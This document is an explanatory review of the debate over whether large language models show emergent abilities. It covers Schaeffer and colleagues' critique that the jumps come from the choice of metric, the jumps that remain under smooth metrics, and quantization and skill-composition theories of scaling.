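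The formula was meant to explain how accuracy falls with length, but it can also test whether the critique holds when errors are not independent. With q = 2, it simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). For a task of length c = 20, suppose each new model has a quarter of the noise of the one before, so that r falls from 0.04 to 0.01, 0.0025 and then 0.000625. Accuracy rises from 6 to 22, 63 and then 98 per cent. Steady improvement still produces a steep climb, so the critique does not depend on p^L being exactly right.

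### Rare successes and small tests

A threshold metric pushes the scores of weak models close to zero, and on a small test they often come out as exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as one divided by the number of questions, so with 100 questions the lowest score above zero is 1 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent has a probability of 0.999^100, or about 0.90, of failing all 100 questions and appearing to have no ability.

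More questions make rare successes easier to detect, but exact match can make successes too rare for even a large test. On the 2,000-problem arithmetic tests in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a model that answers about one question in 1,000 correctly would still score zero about one time in seven. If a model's probability of getting each token right doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, its expected number of correct five-token answers out of 2,000 rises from 0.02 to 0.64, so it will probably still score zero. Sampling many answers to each question can also reveal rare successes. Hu and colleagues used this method to forecast larger models' scores and detected success rates of around one in 100,000.

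Coarse measurement can hide the start of an improvement, but it cannot cause the improvement itself. GPT-3's score on two-digit addition rose sharply from 12 per cent, which is far above the smallest score the test could detect. Coarse measurement is a much stronger objection to the claim that small models lack an ability altogether, which is part of the definition of emergence. A score of zero on a short test is poor evidence that a model completely lacks the ability being tested.

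### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Performance on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply with model size when they scored the outputs by exact match, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance.

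"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tested GPT-3 models on larger sets of two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Every model then beat chance on both tasks, even by exact match, so the small models had appeared to score zero because the original tests had too few problems to detect their low accuracy. As answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell approximately geometrically, as p^L predicts for per-token accuracy p and answer length L, and edit distance grew roughly linearly.

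The main strength of this test is that it holds the outputs fixed, so any difference between the curves must come from the scoring. But OpenAI's public interface offered only four models at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. It did not offer the 13-billion-parameter model, where GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition had jumped. Four data points can't rule out a sharp bend in the 26-fold gap between the two largest models. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the match with their mathematical model as qualitative, which is about as much as the data can support.

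Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues object that answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as a single error even though it is off by 7,000. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure arithmetic skill, but less damaging if the aim is only to find out whether the model's outputs were changing before its exact-match score did.

### The BIG-bench jumps

Most other model families had neither public models nor public outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published scores. They argued that jumps reflecting real changes in the models should appear under every reasonable metric. They applied the BIG-bench organizers' breakthrough score to results under the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics and found possible jumps under at most five. Because a high breakthrough score only suggests emergence, they also checked Wei's hand-labelled list. The labelled jumps occurred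 under four of the 39 metrics, with more than 92 per cent under two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

How much the 92 per cent figure proves depends on how common those two metrics are. If most BIG-bench tasks use one or the other, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. Comparing the same task under different metrics avoids this problem, and Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, whose BIG-bench outputs were public. When they took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

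This is better evidence, though it covers only one model family and a handful of tasks. A model can also improve its Brier score without getting any better at telling right options from wrong ones, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* points out. For example, it may learn how often each option is correct overall and use those frequencies as its probabilities on every question.

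Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that having many metrics to choose from makes striking curves more likely to appear by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, roughly 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which gives some 88,000 combinations, though they put the number at around a million.

### Jumps made to order

In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried to produce jumps by choosing harsh metrics for image networks, in which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities.

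"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) demonstrates the effect of a threshold metric using autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. As that layer gets wider, the average error in the rebuilt images falls smoothly. The paper then defines a metric that counts only the share of images whose error is below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the same networks seem to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

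Two further experiments used classification. In the first, transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but the rise looked abrupt when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit only for labelling every character in a sequence correctly. They got a similar result with an older type of network reading handwritten digits, when they required it to classify every image in a set of up to five correctly. The power rule is well justified for the digits because the images are independent of one another. A network that reads 90 per cent of digits correctly will get five out of five about 59 per cent of the time.

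These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to make a steadily improving network's score jump. They do not show that this happened in GPT-3 or PaLM, since a real change inside a model could produce the same curve. Their main value is to caution against inferring either explanation from the shape of an exact-match graph alone.

### What the critique claims

The paper's central claim is narrower than its title. For a given task and model family, a researcher can make a jump appear or disappear by changing the metric applied to the same outputs, so reported jumps may reflect the choice of metric rather than a fundamental change in the models. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

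Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion before publication. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that other abilities may really appear abruptly. The later wording fits the evidence better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, likewise concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all, because other researchers have since found sharp transitions in smooth metrics too.

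The conference version adds that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which might have thresholds. When an almost-right answer is little better than a wrong one, as CSET says is often the case, a jump in exact match is a real jump in usefulness even if p rose smoothly.

Schaeffer went further in public. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about the preprint, concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quotes him as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not establish this. They rescored existing models on tasks with known answers, after others had reported the jumps. To see an ability coming, someone would have to pick the right smooth metric beforehand, measure it on weaker models and know how high it must go before the model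 succeeds at the task. The critique gives a reason to think that such a metric often exists, but finding it in time is a separate problem.

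## Jumps that remain when the metric is smooth

Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out abilities that really appear abruptly. Some defenders of emergence reply that smooth metrics are the wrong ones to use. Others have looked for jumps that appear even on smooth metrics.

### Whether the smooth metric is the right one

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepts that many jumps flatten out under a smoother metric, but argues that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. He agrees that a smoother metric would be very valuable if it predicted when exact match would rise. A year after his catalogue came out, he had seen no substantial evidence that such a metric could do this.

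The point about usefulness is consistent with the critique. The evidence lacked forecasts, but Hu and colleagues have since begun to provide them.

Some critics attributed the apparent jumps to the logarithmic axis for model size, so Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis. The rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. Berti and colleagues criticise Schaeffer and colleagues for switching to a logarithmic axis for accuracy when they used larger tests. On such an axis, a rise from 10 to 100 per cent looks no bigger than one from 1 to 10.

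Another objection is that the jumps would disappear if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. Surely one extra parameter wouldn't take a model from random guessing to 90 per cent. Wei grants this, but he finds it notable that scores stay flat and then rise, so that nobody could have predicted the rise from the flat part. He points out that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, whereas other behaviour is unpredictable even from a model with half the compute. This is a reasonable defence of emergence, but Wei concedes much of what matters for takeoff, because a curve with a sharp bend can surprise everyone who has seen only the flat part even if it contains no large jump.

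In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the arithmetic in Schaeffer and colleagues' critique but draws a different lesson from it. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. He argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step in a series to succeed. Errors compound in these tasks as they do under exact-match scoring, but the all-or-nothing threshold comes from the task rather than the scoring.

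Barak argues that people often don't know how to break a task into steps until someone has solved it, so they can't measure a model's reliability on each step beforehand and predict when it will succeed. So even a perfect forecast of the loss might not reveal which new tasks a model with ten times the compute will be able to do. Errors would compound less in a model that noticed and repaired its own mistakes. Since Barak derives the jump from steady improvement, his argument supports abrupt consequences, not abrupt changes in the models.

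### Lower perplexity, worse answers

According to the critique, log-probability shows gradual improvement that accuracy hides. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that log-probability can mislead. In its test case, a model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and then has to copy the string.

The proof uses an earlier theorem, which covers most transformers in current use. It shows that changing one symbol in the middle of a long enough input barely changes the probabilities that the model gives to its next token. If a model can confidently copy some string at any length, then flipping one bit in a very long version hardly changes its probabilities, so it writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. But log-perplexity is an average over all the tokens, and only one of them is wrong. If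 the model gave the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, that token has a loss of 13.8, which adds about 0.014 to the average over 1,000 tokens and 0.00014 over 100,000. As the string grows, the log-perplexity on the string that the model gets wrong becomes indistinguishable from that on the string it gets right. The researchers found this pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

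Averaging isn't the only problem. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its chosen answer the probability c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its log-perplexity is

−a · ln(c) − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a worse log loss, 0.70, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Anyone choosing between them by perplexity would pick the less accurate model.

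Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and tested it every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, lower log-perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst log-perplexities.

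These results don't show that any reported jump is real. The averaging argument also needs long outputs, and GPT-3's answers to sums were only a few tokens long, so one wrong token changes the average a lot. But the results do undermine the assumption that a smooth metric shows a model's true ability while accuracy distorts it, especially for unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones people would most like to forecast.

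### Abilities plotted against the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for thresholds in pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of the model, gave it twelve tests, and plotted its scores against its pretraining loss.

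At a given loss, the three models scored about the same, even when a small one had trained for a long time and a large one only briefly. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and factual questions, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to rise.

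A threshold in the loss implies one in model size. If models train on a fixed amount of data, so that their loss follows L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, and an ability appears only when the loss is below η, then it appears only in models with more than

N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. More training data lowers the loss at every size and so lowers this threshold too, which would help explain why abilities kept turning up in smaller models than before.

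Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors over all four options. Both still improved markedly once the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score also improved before that, but the researchers point out that it can do so without any gain in knowledge. A model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25 per cent gets 0.75, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge.

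They apply this argument to the four LaMDA tasks whose jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored them. On their reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than blind guessing on these tasks, so the smooth curves may show the smaller models becoming less overconfident rather than more able. This reading depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which is plausible because one of the published scores would otherwise be too good for the smallest model.

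*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found that the perplexity of the correct options fell smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. The perplexity of the wrong options fell as well, and the two separated only towards the end of training. A model that assigns every option a higher probability hasn't got any better at choosing between them.

This is some of the best evidence against the critique, but it shows a bend rather than a jump. Once the loss fell below the threshold, scores climbed gradually as it fell further. The location of the bend rests on three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained reached it. They scored GSM8K only by exact match, not with a smooth metric, so the critique could still explain two of their four cases. The threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the training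 text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat score can also hide movement in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tests with reported jumps. They scored each model on each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave the right option divided by the total it gave all the options. They then sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them.

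As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then recovered, following a U-shaped curve. Performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse, and then improved again. Below a certain amount of compute, the two patterns roughly cancelled out, so the overall score barely changed. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions started its final improvement.

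Wu and Lo suggest that as models get larger, they first do worse on hard questions because they learn to solve the wrong problem. One MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct answer an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't include the word "doesn't". Wei had already pointed to tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply, and he doubted that any change of metric would smooth them out.

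The results on easy questions are more puzzling. Wu and Lo connect them with double descent, a known pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. A simpler explanation may be that smaller models favour the earlier answer letters. One of the easiest MMLU questions is about the share of Americans who supported the Social Security Act in 1935, and smaller models gave options A to D average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09. That pattern fits a bias towards earlier letters as well as it fits knowledge of the answer. If it is a bias, some questions count as easy only because the answer is A. As larger models lost the bias, they would get worse at "easy" questions and better at "hard" ones without knowing anything new. Wu and Lo's method can't rule this out, because they graded difficulty by the results of the same smaller models whose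 curves they plotted.

Their overall scores don't depend on that sorting, and they cover many models, so they are a useful check on Du and colleagues' results. Under the smooth metric, scores on a Persian question-answering test rose smoothly instead of jumping. But MMLU scores still rose sharply from about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs, and BIG-bench arithmetic scores from about 6 × 10^22.

### Luck between training runs

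Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of models at each size, instead of the usual one, varying only the random seed. The seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Their paper first appeared in 2025 as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* and is now called *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

In one experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit sums. The researchers trained 200 networks at each size. At many sizes, some networks handled the longer sums well, others failed, and few fell in between. Training only one network per size could therefore have produced either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

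The most common result jumped abruptly as the networks grew. But the share of networks that scored above 20 per cent mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those that succeeded. Suppose the chance of success rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and then 90 per cent over five sizes. The typical network fails at the first two sizes and succeeds at the last two, even though the chance of success rises by only 20 points at each step.

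To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues rescored the networks by their highest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the sums. The groups remained under this metric, which has no threshold. The odds of success also had one real discontinuity. No network below a minimum size could do the longer sums, and successful ones appeared abruptly once a network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most networks succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so the size at which a single run succeeds can greatly overstate the size that a skill requires.

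A grammar test shows more clearly what the groups are. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules, moving the main verb's auxiliary and moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second produces an ungrammatical sentence. Three-layer networks followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer networks followed the first rule and scored 100 per cent, while some followed the second and scored zero. A smooth metric showed the same split.

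Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers retrained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They erased its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it from 80 random starting points on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most of the models scored near zero. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or above. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored at about chance or better. The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss on the answers, where a single group would look so divided less than one time in a thousand. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

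The MMLU result is weaker than it sounds, because guessing alone scores 25 per cent. The successful models had mainly learned to reply with one of the four options, and Zhao and colleagues think learning this format drives the jump on MMLU in general. Du and colleagues' results suggest this is not the full explanation. Scores on their reading comprehension test, RACE, improved from the start, even though it used the same kind of multiple-choice questions with worked examples.

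It is also unclear how much luck matters in ordinary pretraining. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness in Pythia, a family of public language models. It also reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by van der Wal and colleagues (2025) in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages in different training runs, with a few large exceptions. If luck matters at the frontier, gradually changing odds will offer little reassurance, because whether a developer's one very large model has an ability will depend partly on chance.

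### In-context learning as a common cause

Lu and colleagues attributed the apparent new abilities mostly to in-context learning, the skill of working out a task from examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks and separated the effects of examples in the prompt, instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than chance on all but two tasks, one testing knowledge of Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and the other testing the grammar of nonsense words. Instruction tuning improved scores, but in the team's view it didn't produce real reasoning.

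If in-context learning explains these abilities, dozens of the tasks in Wei's list could have jumped because one general skill arrived. Dependence on a shared skill would also help explain why so many questions on a test cross the threshold at about the same model size, which the metric-artifact critique leaves unexplained. This explanation doesn't make the change any less sudden, however. The question becomes whether in-context learning itself appears suddenly. If it does, a single hidden change could produce many abilities at once.

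An experiment by Elhady and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues also describe, supports a link between in-context learning and sudden gains in ability. The researchers continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque text, either alone or mixed with 20 per cent English. Both versions reached almost the same perplexity in Basque, but only the one trained with English improved sharply on multiple-choice tests, gaining eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Basque-only version had lost nearly all its in-context learning ability within the first 2,000 steps, while the other had kept more than 94 per cent. The result also suggests a limit to Du and colleagues' claim that models with equal loss have equal ability, which holds when the models learn from the same text but may not when the text differs.

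Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' conclusion applies to later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which do very well at mathematics and science. The doubt is fair because these models went through long reinforcement learning that the older ones did not, although high scores alone are not enough to establish where an ability comes from.

### Which jumps survive

The table sorts the main cases by what happened when researchers replaced a threshold metric.

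| Reported jump | Smoother metric | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition | Token edit distance | Smooth, but with only four model sizes |
| LaMDA on several BIG-bench tasks | Brier score | Smooth, though Du and colleagues dispute what the curves mean |
| Open models on Persian question answering | Squared error on the right option | Smooth |
| Open models on BIG-bench arithmetic | Squared error on the right option | Still sharp |
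| MMLU, in two separate studies | Probability of the right option, Brier score, squared error | Still a bend or a sharp rise |
| C-Eval | Probability of the right option, Brier score | Still a bend |
| Small transformers on sums longer than those in training | Highest loss on any token | Still two groups of runs |

A few more jumps remain under smoother metrics. Wei shows that the loss itself has a large kink on one BIG-bench task, writing English in the phonetic alphabet. Berti and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text. As model size or the share of biographies increased, models went abruptly from memorizing almost none of the biographies to learning them. The change was abrupt even when measured by loss. Berti and colleagues also cite a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for matching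 words and phrases. That case is less convincing because BLEU rewards matching runs of up to four words, so it has some of the compounding that makes exact-match scores jump.

It is unknown how many of the BIG-bench jumps would remain under a smooth metric. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under only a few metrics, but Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer's team counted a jump only if its breakthrough score exceeded 100. A task on which four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would have a breakthrough score of 8.5. GPT-3's two-digit addition, one of the steepest climbs on record, has a score of about 33 and would not have counted either.

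Some of the disagreement arises because people treat two kinds of smooth metric as interchangeable. One kind measures only the probability of the right answer, and it tends to improve steadily, as OpenAI found for arithmetic in 2020. The other kind compares the right answer with the wrong ones, and the jumps on MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic persist under it. Both results can hold for the same models if right and wrong answers become more probable together for a long time before their probabilities diverge. But there are exceptions, since the Persian test became smooth under the second kind of metric and the phonetic alphabet task kept its kink under the first.

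Using a smooth metric is also only one of the checks an emergence claim should pass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the examples from them, and looking inside the network for a change that comes before the change in score. MMLU, the best-supported case, passes the first check in two independent studies, but a change in how models handle the answer format could still explain part of the rise in scores.

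## Theories in which smooth loss is made of many small jumps

The metric-artifact critique relies on the premise that a model's loss on one particular task falls as smoothly as its overall loss. Several theories do without that premise. Suppose text contains a thousand kinds of pattern, all equally common, and the loss on each kind falls from 3 to 1 the moment the model learns it. Each drop lowers the average loss by only 0.002. If the drops come at different times, the overall curve looks smooth even though the loss on each kind of pattern falls suddenly.

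### The quantization model

Most later work of this kind builds on *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). They propose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, after Max Planck's quanta of energy. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are needed more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. With more parameters or more training, it learns more quanta.

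They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions equal to

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over every k, which makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on exactly one skill. Its average loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has a loss of

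L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

So the excess above a is b − a times the combined frequency of all the skills that the model still lacks. Approximating that sum by an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

which is a power law in the number of skills. The table works this out for α = 1, b = 3 and a = 1.

| Skill | Share of predictions that need it | Overall loss before learning it | Overall loss after |
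|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.8% | 3.000 | 1.784 |
| 2nd | 15.2% | 1.784 | 1.480 |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 1.480 | 1.345 |
| 4th | 3.8% | 1.345 | 1.269 |
| 5th | 2.4% | 1.269 | 1.220 |
| 100th | 0.006% | 1.0122 | 1.0121 |

When the model learns the 100th skill, the loss on the few predictions that need it falls from 3 to 1, just as it did for the first skill. But the overall loss changes only in the fourth decimal place.

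If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls with model size N as N^(−α). If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, learning a rarer skill takes more text, and the excess loss falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two into one formula. Rereading the same text supplies no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text it is trained on.

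The theory also predicts that scores will jump on a test whose questions all depend on one skill, or on several close together in the list, and rise gradually on a test that draws on skills from all over the list.

### Parity puzzles

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data that fits their assumptions. A small network received 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 tasks. Each task was to say whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones, and the network had to learn which three. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell as a smooth power law.

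The exponents matched the predictions less closely. Learning time should have been inversely proportional to a task's frequency p, but it was proportional to p^(−0.81), so the loss fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent. The paper proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network starts learning some skills only after it has finished learning others.

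The choice of parity also makes jumps more likely. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help in guessing the answer, so partial success is almost impossible. The experiment shows that abrupt learning can add up to a smooth power law, but it can't show that the skills behind ordinary text are also all-or-nothing.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out why each skill should arrive abruptly. They replaced the network with a much simpler model in which the strength of skill k, written R_k, is the product of two parameters, one for each layer. Under gradient descent, the standard training method, the strength grows at the rate

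dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k)

where η is the learning rate, p_k the skill's frequency and S its full strength. Growth is slow while R_k is tiny, because each parameter's progress depends on the size of the other. It speeds up as both grow and slows again near S, so the result is an S-shaped curve.

The time before skill k appears is proportional to 1/p_k, and therefore to k^(α+1). With α = 0.6, if the first skill appears after 1,000 training steps, the next four should appear after about 3,000, 5,800, 9,200 and 13,100.

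To check this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on five parity tasks. After they fitted one constant to a network that learned a single task, the formula predicted when the skills would emerge in the five-task network. They did the same for the amount of data and the network's width, fitting one constant for each. A transformer's learning times also followed k^(α+1).

The formula predicted well when skills appeared, but was less accurate about how they developed. The network took longer to finish learning each skill than the formula predicted, and its results at different widths varied a lot between runs. The simple model also has the skills built in, whereas a network must discover them. But predicting from one skill to the next is a stricter test than fitting a curve to jumps that have already happened.

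By the same analysis, when a model learns skills one at a time, the k-th skill removes about α/k of the remaining excess loss. In the table above, the fifth skill removes 18 per cent, close to the predicted 20 per cent, and the hundredth removes 1 per cent.

### Single tokens in real language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. Loss on some tokens dropped all at once at a particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. This distinction lets the theory account for gradual improvement but makes it harder to test, because a token that depends on many skills looks the same as one that a model learns gradually. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might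 be the simpler explanation, and that without repeated training runs, some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the model's parameters in training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group size falls with rank with a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot, and they measured −1.24. This is only weak support, because they put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the parity data it gave a slope of −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4.

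Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since studied individual tokens in much larger experiments. For *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, they trained more than 110 models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and recorded the midpoint of its main drop. Later midpoints were progressively rarer, roughly following a power law. Early and late drops had nearly the same shape when aligned. The researchers could use that shape and the distribution of midpoints to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell as they increased training steps, data or model size.

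Part of this agreement is automatic, since curves that fit every token must add up to roughly the total. The informative finding is that timing alone accounts for most of the overall shape. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the loss on the same token also dropped at about the same time in three runs with different random seeds, which makes noise a less likely explanation. When they then gave more weight to text the model was about to become able to learn, the loss fell 11 per cent faster.

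An S-shaped curve can be wide, however, so a good fit doesn't prove that a token's loss fell suddenly. The method also picks out only the largest drop for each token, which may be why the results look cleaner than the mixture of sharp and gradual curves in Pythia. Nor does the loss on a single token measure a skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) comes closer to measuring skills by finding groups of examples that improve together while the average loss falls smoothly.

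### Skills that build on other skills

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, each contributing separately to the loss. Michaud and colleagues concede that a hierarchy of skills might be more realistic. For example, a network may learn to compute x⁸ much more easily if it first learns squaring and then applies it three times.

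Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add prerequisites of this kind. In their version, a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, where the difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. Sixty-four separate parity tasks again produced sharp individual drops in loss and a smooth average, which fell over a span 22.6 times as wide as the typical task's drop.

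They then trained a network on 32 tasks that each combined a private parity with one shared between tasks. In the case they show, the loss fell to half a bit when the network learned the private parity, stayed there for a while, and dropped sharply when it learned the shared one. A smooth total loss could therefore hide several steps within a single task. Prerequisites also make larger jumps possible, because learning one skill that many tasks depend on could complete them all at about the same time.

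### How falling loss improves combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, also connect loss to skills, but they don't assume skills are all-or-nothing. They take the passages that require a skill and measure a model's competence at it as the share of those passages on which the model answers comprehension questions correctly.

They begin with why a small fall in loss can matter so much. The scaling law that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla is

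L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and 1.61 the irreducible loss E. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the loss is 2.10, of which 0.49 is excess. Ten times as much of both brings the loss down to 1.86. That is a fall of only 12 per cent, but it halves the excess, which is the part that reflects the model's misunderstandings.

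The theory then assumes that a model's error on suitable multiple-choice questions about a passage closely tracks its excess loss, and that each passage requires k skills drawn at random from a very large set. Because the skills are drawn at random, a model that fails on few passages cannot be bad at many skills.

Let θ be the share of passages on which the model makes a serious mistake. Leave out the worst fraction f of skills. Each of the others fails in at most a share s of the passages that need it, provided that

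H(θ) < kθ · [x log(x/f) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − f))]

where x = fs/θ and H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). If each passage needs eight skills and the model errs on 10 per cent of passages, at least 80 per cent of skills fail no more than about 31 per cent of the time. If the model errs on 5 per cent, the limit for single skills drops to about 16 per cent, and the old limit of 31 per cent now applies to pairs of skills.

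In general, halving the excess loss makes the guarantee for pairs of skills as good as it previously was for single skills. A second halving does the same for groups of four, and a third for groups of eight. Arora and Goyal imagine 10,000 skills and a model that is good at each of them after training on 10 billion tokens. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold three times, to 10 trillion tokens, should produce a model that is good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10^32 of these combinations, so the training data can include only a tiny fraction of them. Each tenfold increase takes about a hundred times as much compute.

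The guarantees are mathematically proved, but their assumptions are hard to test because nobody has a list of the skills. Arora and Goyal give an example of a chatbot combining several language skills in a few lines of text and leave a thorough evaluation to later work. They also can't say how fast the loss falls within a particular subject, such as mathematics, which a forecast of a specific ability would need.

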